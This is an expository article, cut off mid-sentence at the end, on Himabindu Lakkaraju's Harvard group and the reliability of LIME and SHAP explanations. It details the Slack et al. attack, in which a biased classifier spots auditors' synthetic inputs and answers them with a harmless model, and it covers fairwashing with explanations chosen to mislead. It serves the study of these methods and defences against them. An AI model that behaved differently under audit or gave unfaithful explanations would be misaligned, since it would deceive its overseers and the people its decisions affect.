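# The Reliability of Post-Hoc Explanations: Himabindu Lakkaraju's Research Group at Harvard

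## Post-hoc explanations and the Harvard group that tests them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after the fact. People ask for one when they cannot follow the model directly. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to score loan applications from 0 to 1, with higher scores for applicants who are more likely to repay. The loan officer sees one applicant's score of 0.8 next to a short list of what contributed to it, with +0.3 for income and 0 for existing debt. The officer may approve the loan, tell the applicant that debt played no part, or assure a regulator that the model bases its scores on income. Each of these actions relies on the list accurately describing what the model did. Since 2020, the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and her research group at Harvard have tested whether such explanations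 are reliable, at first for models that score borrowers and criminal defendants and later for language models that explain their answers in prose.

In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a fellowship programme that supports her work, Lakkaraju argued that doctors and loan officers need explanations of the models they use. The models are good but not perfect, she said, and the doctor or loan officer remains accountable for the decision. That person has to know which factors went into a score to judge when to overrule it. A wrong explanation can therefore do harm of its own, by leading them to trust a score they should have overruled.

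Some models need no separate explanation. Anyone can read a scorecard that adds two points for steady employment and subtracts three for a missed payment, or a decision tree with a handful of branches. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. But the most accurate models on large datasets are often neural networks or combinations of many decision trees, which even experts struggle to interpret. Companies also keep some models secret. A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot see or readily understand. Some researchers hold that high-stakes decisions should rest only on models that people can read, an approach that competes with post-hoc explanation.

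The loan officer's list is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Such a list can be judged by its fidelity or its faithfulness, which the literature often fails to distinguish. Fidelity is how often an explanation, when used as a model itself, gives the same outputs as the model it explains. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Suppose the bank's model uses only postcodes, and richer applicants live in certain postcodes. An explanation that predicts approval from income would match the model on nearly every application, so its fidelity would be high, but it would be unfaithful because the model doesn't use income.

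Fidelity is easy to measure, since a tester can run the explanation and the model on the same inputs and count the matches. Faithfulness is much harder to measure, because nobody can directly observe how a complex model reaches its decision. Researchers use proxies instead, but the results differ from task to task, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, which brings faithfulness close to fidelity again. In the postcode case, the result would depend on which related inputs the tester picked. The income explanation would do well on ordinary applicants and fail on a rich applicant with an address in a poor area.

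### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave almost like a simple formula near any one input, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight.

LIME starts from the input that needs explaining and makes many perturbations, that is, altered copies of it. For a text, a perturbation is the same text with some words removed. For a row of numbers such as a loan application, one way is to add random noise to every value, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did. LIME then runs the black box on every copy, records the outputs, and gives each copy a weight according to its nearness to the original. Finally it fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, with near copies counting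 for more than distant ones. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the black box and the sum runs over the perturbations *z*. The squared bracket measures how far *g*'s output is from *f*'s on one copy. The nearness weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that someone has to choose. An identical copy has weight 1, a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has weight 0.02. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and his co-authors capped the number of words in *g* so that a person could understand the result.

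LIME's developers demonstrated it on a classifier they had trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that the accuracy figure did not reveal. This is one of the strongest cases for post-hoc explanation, partly because the researchers could check the explanation against the data.

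Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it well. They noted, too, that some rules can't be expressed in the terms an explanation uses. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which a list of important patches can't convey.

### The Shapley value and SHAP

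Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights and penalty were rules of thumb. To determine attributions on principle instead, they used the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

The loan officer's list came from a calculation of this kind. Suppose the score is 0.5 when neither feature is known, 0.7 with income alone, 0.4 with debt alone and 0.8 with both. The amount income adds to the score depends on whether debt is already known, so the Shapley value averages that amount over both possible orders of the features.

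| Order in which the features become known | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 | 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| Average | +0.3 | 0 |

The averages add up to 0.3, the difference between the starting score of 0.5 and the final score of 0.8. Debt averages zero because it lowers the score by 0.1 in one order and raises it by 0.1 in the other. The model still uses debt, so an officer would be wrong to tell the applicant that it played no part.

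With *M* features the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*; with two features it is always one half. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only this one meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's actual output. A feature that is absent must receive zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

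That proof establishes how to divide the score once v(S) is settled, but not what it means for a feature to be unknown, and most models cannot run with a blank in the input. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in *S*. In practice, the software fills the gaps with values from other records, usually as if the features were independent. This can produce an applicant aged 19 with thirty years in the same job. Such a record is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs the model receives in ordinary use. LIME's random noise produces such records too, and in 2020 Slack and his co-authors exploited this to hide a model's bias from both methods.

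The other difficulty is that exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added, since twenty features make more than a million sets. Kernel SHAP instead samples the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, as LIME does, but with no complexity penalty and with weights that follow from the Shapley formula. The weights are largest for copies in which very few or nearly all features are known. With ten features, a copy with one known feature has weight 0.1, and a copy with five has weight 0.0014. LIME and Kernel SHAP are therefore closely related, and they differ mainly in which copies they count as near the original.

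Gradient methods instead use the model's equations to compute how fast the output would change if each feature changed by a tiny amount. In their basic form, they need access to those equations but no altered copies of the input, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs for such copies.

### The COMPAS data

Several of the Harvard group's experiments use records of criminal defendants scored by COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial system from Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica reporters assembled the data in 2016 and described their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people rated in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 rated before trial, and searched public records for new arrests within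 two years.

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the scores were biased. Northpointe defended them on other measures, and ProPublica's own count shows why the two could disagree, since similar shares of the defendants with medium or high scores went on to reoffend (63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants). The dispute helped start a research field, and because ProPublica published its files, they became a standard benchmark.

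Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica kept people with less than two years of follow-up in its two-year file only if they had reoffended. The file of 7,214 people therefore includes 998 too many reoffenders, and its two-year reoffending rate is 45.1% instead of the 36.2% that a consistent cutoff gives. The error rates that ProPublica compared hardly change with that correction.

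The surplus of reoffenders in the data matters less for tests of explanation methods than it would for a study of crime. Slack and colleagues used a version with 6,172 defendants, 51.4% of them African-American, whose records include criminal history, demographic details and time in jail. They built the biased model themselves and made race the only feature it used, so they knew the right explanation before they ran LIME or SHAP. Such an experiment needs the data to provide realistic inputs, and it can do so despite the surplus.

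### Lakkaraju and AI4LIFE

Himabindu Lakkaraju received her doctorate from Stanford in 2018 and joined Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow that November. She has been an assistant professor there since January 2020, with appointments in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. Her research group is called AI4LIFE. In 2020 she co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative, which aims to make the field easier to enter and to bring researchers and practitioners together.

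Dylan Slack, who worked on the attack on LIME and SHAP and several later papers, was a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine. Satyapriya Krishna and Tessa Han earned their doctorates at Harvard and led the group's work on conflicts between explanation methods. Suraj Srinivas, Chirag Agarwal and Martin Pawelczyk joined as postdoctoral fellows, and Usha Bhalla as a doctoral student. The largest grants on Lakkaraju's CV are $600,000 each from Google and Harvard's D^3 Institute and $550,664 from the National Science Foundation. Amazon, JPMorgan and OpenAI have given smaller sums, so some of the funding comes from companies that build or use the kinds of models the group examines.

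The research has shifted from classifiers toward language models. In ML Anthology's publication list, *Lakkaraju, Himabindu*, the papers from 2020 to 2022 mostly concern classifiers, many of them for tabular data (rows of named features such as income or prior arrests), and recourse, meaning a change a person could make that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Papers on language models first appear in 2023 and make up most of the list by 2025. Work on the older questions continues. In a February talk, *On the Statistical Foundations of Auditing and Accountability in Modern ML Systems*, Lakkaraju (2026) discussed the uncertainty of feature attributions and ways to trace a model's failure to one stage of its training.

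## How a biased classifier can hide from LIME and SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on a model's outputs for records that don't resemble real ones, and in 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. They built classifiers that judged real cases by race or gender alone, yet in most test cases LIME and SHAP ranked some other feature first. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, likened the trick to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and cut emissions only during them.

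### A classifier in two parts

The attack assumes a deployer who has a biased classifier and wants permission to use it for decisions about bail, parole or credit. An auditor, perhaps a regulator or a customer, can only submit inputs to the classifier and read the outputs. The auditor therefore runs LIME or SHAP and will refuse permission if race or gender appears important. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes a version that is harder for both sides. The auditor sees only the final decision, without probabilities, and the deployer doesn't know which explanation method the auditor will use or when the audit will happen.

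Such an auditor is better off than someone who has to accept the company's own explanations. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compared a company that explains its decisions over a network with a nightclub bouncer, who can give any reason he likes for turning people away. They proved that a user with a single explanation cannot rule out a lie, and calculated that a user who compared several explanations would rarely detect a lie in practice. An auditor using LIME or SHAP computes the explanation from the classifier's actual outputs, which seems to avoid this problem, but most of those outputs are for artificial records that don't describe real people.

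Slack and colleagues plotted LIME's copies of the COMPAS records together with the real records, using principal component analysis, which condenses many features into a few combined ones. Even with only two combined features, the copies were spread out very differently from the real records. Like the 19-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job, many copies combine values that don't go together in real life.

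If copies are this easy to recognise, a deployer can treat them differently. The classifier that Slack and colleagues proposed has two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here *f* is the biased classifier and ψ is an innocuous one that uses only features unrelated to race or gender. A third model, the detector, classifies each record as real or artificial. The system uses *f* for real applicants and defendants and ψ for the auditor's copies.

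### Why the explanation changes

LIME fits its linear model to the classifier's outputs for the copies. Carmichael and Scheirer, for example, ran it with 5,000 samples for each explanation, and the person's own record can be at most one of them. If the detector recognises the rest as copies, LIME fits the model to ψ. The explanation may describe ψ very well, but ψ isn't used to make decisions about real people. Checking the explanation's fidelity on more such copies would not reveal the problem, because the explanation would match the classifier's outputs for them.

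Slack and colleagues showed how LIME explained the biased classifier's result for one COMPAS defendant. Race had a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature had 0. The sign shows the direction in which a feature pushed the output, and LIME ranks features by the size of their coefficients. The researchers then replaced the biased classifier with the two-part classifier, using a ψ that relied only on a decoy, a made-up feature unrelated to race. The coefficient for race became 0 and the decoy's became 0.42, even though the defendant's own result still depended only on race.

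SHAP is harder to fool completely because its attributions have to add up to the difference between the actual output for this person, which still comes from *f*, and the average output. As a simplified example, suppose a record has ten features, including race and a decoy that is 0 or 1 at random. The biased classifier returns 1, for high risk, if a defendant is African-American and 0 otherwise, and ψ returns the decoy. Half of the records that SHAP uses to fill gaps belong to African-American defendants, and the detector recognises every copy. The attributions for an African-American defendant whose decoy is 0 are as follows.

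| Classifier | Race | Each decoy | Each remaining feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier alone | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-part classifier, one decoy | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two-part classifier, two decoys | +0.1 | −0.15 | +0.1 | 0.5 |

While any feature is unknown, the record is a copy, so the output comes from ψ. That output averages 0.5 until the decoy is known and is 0 afterwards, which contributes −0.5 to the decoy's score. Once all ten features are known, the record is the real one, and *f* returns 1 where ψ would have returned 0. SHAP credits this extra 1 to whichever feature came last. Each feature comes last in a tenth of the orders, so each receives +0.1. Race therefore gets the same score as the eight features that neither part of the classifier uses. If the defendant's decoy had been 1, both parts would have returned 1, and race would have scored 0.

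With two decoys, ψ returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither decoy is informative without the other, so they share the −0.5 equally. Each ends up at −0.15, only slightly larger in size than the +0.1 for race, so a few mistakes by the detector could put race back in first place. Slack and colleagues similarly attributed SHAP's partial resistance to the adding-up condition, which spreads the attributions over several features when no single one stands out.

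### The 2020 experiment

Besides COMPAS, Slack and colleagues used two other public datasets. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 communities in the United States and records whether each one's violent crime rate is above the median. The biased classifier for this dataset used only the share of white residents, which ranges from under 3% to over 99%. German Credit labels 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad customers, and its biased classifier used only gender. The researchers set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing.

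For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoys were made-up random features. A real auditor might well ask why a company scores defendants on a column of random numbers. The German Credit test was the most realistic of the three because its decoy was a real feature that a lender could plausibly defend, the loan rate as a percentage of the applicant's income.

| Dataset | LIME: decoy ranked first (one decoy) | SHAP: sensitive feature not first (one decoy) | SHAP: sensitive feature not first (two decoys) | SHAP version: agreement with the biased classifier |
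|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. When the classifier used two decoy features, they ranked first and second in nearly every LIME explanation for the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets, and the sensitive feature ranked third about as often as any other feature. The classifiers built to deceive LIME gave the same output as the original biased classifier on every test case, so they kept all of their bias.

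These failures are serious because a classifier that uses only one feature should be the easiest kind to explain. Race was the only feature this classifier used, so LIME could not reasonably have left it out as a minor factor. The experiment measured only feature rankings and did not test whether an auditor who saw them would have approved the classifier.

The last column of the table shows what the deployer gives up to deceive SHAP. The detector mistakes some real cases for copies, so they get the output of ψ. On Communities and Crime, the two-part classifier disagreed with the biased one in 25% of test cases. Because a random decoy matches the biased output about half the time, the detector must have misjudged roughly half of the real communities. But the disagreement rate seems to depend on the details of the set-up. When Carmichael and Scheirer rebuilt the attack with one decoy, agreement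 was 97% on Communities and Crime, 93% on COMPAS and 83% on German Credit.

The deployer also has to design the classifier to deceive the explanation method the auditor will use. A classifier built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and one built to deceive SHAP deceived LIME only to varying degrees. An auditor who ran both would therefore have a better chance of detecting the bias than one who ran either alone. Changing one method's settings helped much less. Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood and its measure of distance, and the attack worked equally well. It also survived changes to the number of typical records SHAP uses to fill in missing values.

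The attack's success depends on how well the detector tells copies from real records. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of the copies and raises few false alarms. On COMPAS, LIME still ranked race first when the score was low but became very vulnerable once the score passed 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45, but the effect grew gradually, and the deployer needed a very accurate detector to hide race completely. In Carmichael and Scheirer's version, which weighted real records and copies equally, the detector was right 99% of the time for LIME and between 71% and 85% of the time for SHAP. LIME's copies are much easier to detect, probably because its noise changes every value, whereas SHAP keeps some of the person's original values.

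Researchers have since found many other ways to manipulate explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys over 50 papers on attacks and defences. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) covers an attack on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they could change to get a different decision.

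### Making the copies more realistic

Baniecki and Biecek described an open debate over whether to repair explanation methods or to train models so that their explanations are harder to manipulate. A dishonest deployer has no reason to train such a model, so the auditor has to repair the explanation method. The obvious way is to make altered copies that the detector can't tell from real inputs.

In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020), Saito, Capel and colleagues replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce realistic artificial records by training against another that learns to distinguish them from real ones. They tested the new version, CTGAN-LIME, against a deployer who expected ordinary LIME and against one who had a copy of the generator. The table shows how often each method ranked the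 sensitive feature first.

| Method and deployer | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME, deployer prepared for it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CTGAN-LIME, deployer prepared for ordinary LIME | 99.7% | 61.2% | 2.2% |
| CTGAN-LIME, deployer has the generator | 82.7% | 16.8% | 0.6% |

The defence nearly solved the problem on COMPAS, which has nine features, but failed on Communities and Crime, which has 100. Results there were better by the looser standard of whether the share of white residents appeared among the ten most important features. When Saito and colleagues also discarded the least convincing artificial records, it did so in 84% of cases, and in 83% when the deployer had the generator, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME. An auditor who already suspected racial bias and read down to tenth place would usually have found the bias.

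Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three other generators and assumed from the start that the deployer had the same ones. Two of them made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, while the third made it less robust. None solved the problem on Communities and Crime. The researchers suspected that the cause was exact dependencies between features, such as the percentages of residents from different racial groups, which have to add up to 100. A generator is unlikely to reproduce such a rule, so a detector can learn to identify generated records that break it.

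The generators helped SHAP less than LIME, perhaps because SHAP still combines artificial values with the person's real ones. A third method, IME, which estimates Shapley values by direct sampling without fitting a linear model, was already fairly robust. The generators also considerably changed LIME's explanations of models that weren't designed to deceive it, but barely changed those of SHAP and IME.

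Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) presented Neighbourhood SHAP, which uses no generator, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. It still fills the gaps with values from real records, but gives more weight to records that resemble the person's own. A young applicant would then mostly get the job histories of other young applicants. As the researchers narrowed the neighbourhood, detectors became worse at telling the combined records from real ones. When they repeated the COMPAS attack on ten randomly chosen defendants, the decoy had no effect on the explanations. Ten defendants is a small sample, and the researchers warned that distances become less meaningful when records have many features, where the generators also struggled.

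Neighbourhood SHAP also changes what the attributions mean, because it compares a case with similar cases, while ordinary SHAP compares it with the whole population. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrated this with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. For one very warm day, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, because people rent more bicycles on warm days than on cold ones. Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one, because among very warm days the hotter ones have slightly fewer rentals. Both attributions are reasonable, since they are based on different comparisons.

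### The cost of using only realistic records

A more thorough solution is to define the Shapley value so that unrealistic records can't affect it. The conditional Shapley value does this by averaging over the values that usually accompany the known features, instead of filling a gap with a value from any record. The deployer then gains nothing from changing the classifier's behaviour on such records. But Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, showed that this method can give similar credit to two correlated features when the model uses only one.

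This is a serious drawback in an audit for bias. If race and postcode match perfectly in a town, and a classifier uses only race, knowing either feature is enough to predict the output with certainty. Whichever feature is known first therefore gets all the credit, and since each comes first in half of the orders, each gets half of the credit overall. A classifier that used only postcode would produce the same attributions, so the auditor could not tell which feature the company was using, although the law may treat them differently.

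Ordinary SHAP can separate the two cases because it tests the classifier on combinations that never occur in the town, such as residents of one race with the other's postcode. These unrealistic records give SHAP information that real ones don't contain, but a dishonest deployer can use a classifier that behaves differently on them, so the auditor can trust that information only if the deployer is honest.

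Taufiq and colleagues proposed a compromise, ManifoldShap. It fills gaps largely as ordinary SHAP does, without favouring values that tend to occur together, but then leaves out records outside a chosen region of realistic data. They showed that changes to the model outside that region no longer affect the explanation, and that the method is much less sensitive to correlations than the conditional approach. The auditor must decide which records count as realistic, for instance by training a detector much like the deployer's. In a town where race and postcode match perfectly, no mixed records would be left to compare, so the method works only when the correlation is weaker.

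### Detecting the two parts

Carmichael and Scheirer looked for the switch between the two parts. Their method assumes that a classifier usually gives similar records the same output. For any record, it finds the 15 nearest real records and compares *s*, the distance to those with the same output, with *o*, the distance to those with the other output. The record's score is

o / (o + s)

If the neighbours with the same output are at distance 1 and those with the other output are at distance 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.25, which means the classifier's output is surprising for that kind of record. An auditor scores a set of real records and a set of copies, and suspects an attack if the copies score much lower overall.

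The researchers tested the method on ten attacks and six honest uses of a classifier. With a suitable threshold, it caught every attack without a false alarm. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's copies are so unrealistic that even an honest classifier gives surprising outputs for them. The result for SHAP is much more convincing, because LIME's narrow range comes from the same experiments that the threshold is supposed to classify, and an auditor with a new dataset couldn't be sure it still held.

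The auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation by discarding copies with surprising outputs, replacing them with new ones, and running LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. This made race the top-ranked feature again in the COMPAS explanations. In one LIME case on Communities and Crime, the repair was only partial, as the share of white residents ranked second more often but did not rank first more often.

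The auditor needs representative real records for this, although on COMPAS the method worked almost as well with a tenth of the data. The auditor also has to submit many copies without making the deployer suspicious. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a deployer who uses the trick only occasionally, which would be harder to detect. They noted that a company might disguise its classifier for reasons other than hiding bias, such as to stop competitors from copying it. An alarm therefore proves only that the classifier treats copies differently from real records, not that it is biased.

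### Combining LIME and SHAP

Combining LIME and SHAP might help if an attack built for LIME does not work on SHAP. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) first repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. A decoy that ranks high in only one explanation gets a small product. The combined method's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually, whereas LIME alone fails abruptly.

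Multiplying LIME and SHAP values can also work against the auditor. In the COMPAS case described earlier, LIME's coefficient for race fell to 0.0, so its product with any SHAP value was also zero. The ranking then depends on whatever small values remain. Chauhan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had used only detectors built for LIME or for SHAP, not for the combination. They had not compared the quality of SHLIME's ordinary explanations either. SHLIME takes little computation and needs no extra data, but so far it has been tested only against deployers who don't know about it.

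### Checking explanations against real records

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) introduces AXE, which tests explanations by checking whether the features they rank highest are enough to predict the model's output. If an explanation ranks race first, for example, AXE finds the real defendants most similar to each defendant in race alone and predicts that the model will give that defendant the same output as most of them. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions. AXE creates no artificial records, so it never triggers the deployer's detector.

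Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 attack in ten versions, and the true explanation scored higher than the decoy in all of them. On COMPAS, with one decoy and a classifier built to deceive LIME, race scored 0.99 and the decoy 0.74. They also tried two common quality measures, both included in OpenXAI, a benchmark from Lakkaraju's group. Both measures alter the features that an explanation ranks highest or lowest and check how much the output changes, so they also rely on artificial records. One ranked a decoy above the true explanation or failed to distinguish the two in three of the ten versions, and the other did so in seven.

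The classifiers in this test used a single feature, which makes their outputs easy to predict from that feature. The researchers also wrote the competing explanations themselves, so the right answer was always among them. In a real audit, someone would have to think of race as a possible explanation, though that would be easy in an audit for racial bias. Correlation is the bigger obstacle, because in the imaginary town an explanation that named postcode would score exactly as well as one that named race.

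AXE, the generators and the detection method all need real records, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argued that the law should give inspectors access to a model's training data. An inspector with such records could have caught the 2020 classifiers without any explanation method. The biased COMPAS classifier rated every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, which a count of its outputs by race would have shown. Explanations would be more useful for a subtler classifier, whose outputs differ between groups either because it uses race or because it uses a feature correlated with race, such as the number of prior arrests. The more closely that feature tracks race, the harder it is to tell from real records which of them the classifier uses.

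## Whether a post-hoc explanation can prove a model fair

A company can also deceive an auditor without anything as elaborate as the two-part classifier, by using an ordinary biased model and choosing which explanation of it to show. The auditor may check the explanation's fidelity, but fidelity can be high even when the explanation is wrong about which feature the model uses.

Suppose a lender's model rejects every Black applicant and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 are Black. 480 of the Black applicants live north of the river, and 480 of the others live south of it. The lender tells a regulator that the model rejects people with northern postcodes. This explanation matches 960 of the 1,000 decisions, a fidelity of 96%, but it is unfaithful because the model doesn't use postcodes. It gets the decision wrong for the 20 Black applicants in the south and the 20 other applicants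 in the north.

An explanation can also wrongly indicate that a model depends on race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, pointed out that most models of reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the available data. A rule that predicts arrest from race could therefore match such a model fairly well, although the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when its reporters fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. The criticism doesn't affect their comparison of error rates, which needs no assumption about how COMPAS works.

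Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even perfect fidelity is no protection. If two features always have the same value, a rule based on one matches a model based on the other in every case. They also gave a condition for the more common situation in which the match is imperfect. A misleading explanation exists if

d + 2r + a ≤ t

Here *d* is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model, and *t* is the most disagreement a user will accept. The term *r* is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that avoids the objectionable features. It counts twice because the proof goes from the model to the substitute and back. The term *a* is the fidelity lost by keeping those features out of a readable explanation of the substitute. If *d* and *a* are each 1% and *r* is 2%, the sum is 6%, so a user who accepts 6% disagreement can be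 misled.

### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and 31 had some familiarity with it. They showed the students the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, and asked which a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender were the clearest choices to leave out. The most popular features to include were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

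The researchers instead built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two popular features. It was correct for 83% of the defendants held back for testing. They wrote it as if-then rules so they could show some participants the model itself and learn whether people who understood it would trust it.

To explain the model, they adapted MUSE, an earlier method from Lakkaraju and colleagues that searches for short if-then rules closely matching a model. They removed any candidate rule that mentioned a forbidden feature and made the search favor the popular ones. They used different settings to produce three explanations with similar fidelity.

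In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random. They had to say whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it, and why.

| What the participant saw | Race and gender included | Jail and missed court dates included | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
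| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the popular features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most still trusted a model whose explanation left out race and gender. The reasons participants gave also mostly concerned those two features. With about ten people in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the drop to 10% when race and gender appeared is much too large to be chance.

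Lakkaraju and Bastani attributed the high fidelity to other features that carry information about race and gender. Fidelity would also be high if race and gender changed only a few of the model's decisions. In either case, the students approved a model they would have rejected had they seen its rules.

The other six students could use MUSE to ask questions about the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to show that interactive explanations solve the problem, but the result suggests that it matters whether users can choose the questions.

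### Fairwashing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) considered a company that wants to hide unequal results. They defined fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of people who receive a given prediction. If a model predicts high incomes for 30% of men and 17% of women, the gap is 0.13.

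Their program, LaundryML, generates many short lists of if-then rules as possible explanations of a model. It looks for lists that make this quantity small:

(1 − β) · mismatch + β · gap + λK

The mismatch is the share of decisions on which the rules disagree with the model, *K* is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty per rule. The company raises β to make the explanation look fairer, which usually makes it less faithful to the model. The company can then pick whichever list suits it best.

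The researchers imagined a group of people who sue the company and demand one explanation for all the decisions about them. For a model that predicted income from census records, LaundryML found an explanation with a fidelity of 90.8% that reduced the apparent gap from 0.13 to 0.058. For a model trained on ProPublica's data, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%. That explanation got about a quarter of the decisions wrong, so it would do little to hide the gap from anyone who checked it.

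This kind of deception has a limit because the gap depends only on the decisions. An explanation that matched all of them would have the same gap as the model, and an imperfect one can understate the gap by at most the sum of its mismatch rates in the two groups. An auditor who requires high fidelity within each group can therefore prevent a large understatement. The same requirement would not have exposed the bail explanations, because they reproduced nearly all of the decisions while hiding the features behind them.

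People who complain individually have less protection, because the explanation has to match only one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues looked for such explanations for 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the census model. With the strongest fairness setting, they found an explanation for every woman that matched her result and had no gap among similar people. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, and leave out the fact that belonging to the favoured group would have secured it too.

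In the 2019 experiments, the group explanations had slightly lower fidelity for people outside the group they were made for, which might have helped an auditor detect them. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations can work for new people and even for other models, and concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

### When interests conflict

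Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argued that these are not isolated tricks. They distinguished cooperative contexts, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient want different things. A bank that has refused a loan, for instance, gains nothing by helping the applicant challenge the refusal. Their argument against post-hoc explanations in adversarial contexts has five premises:

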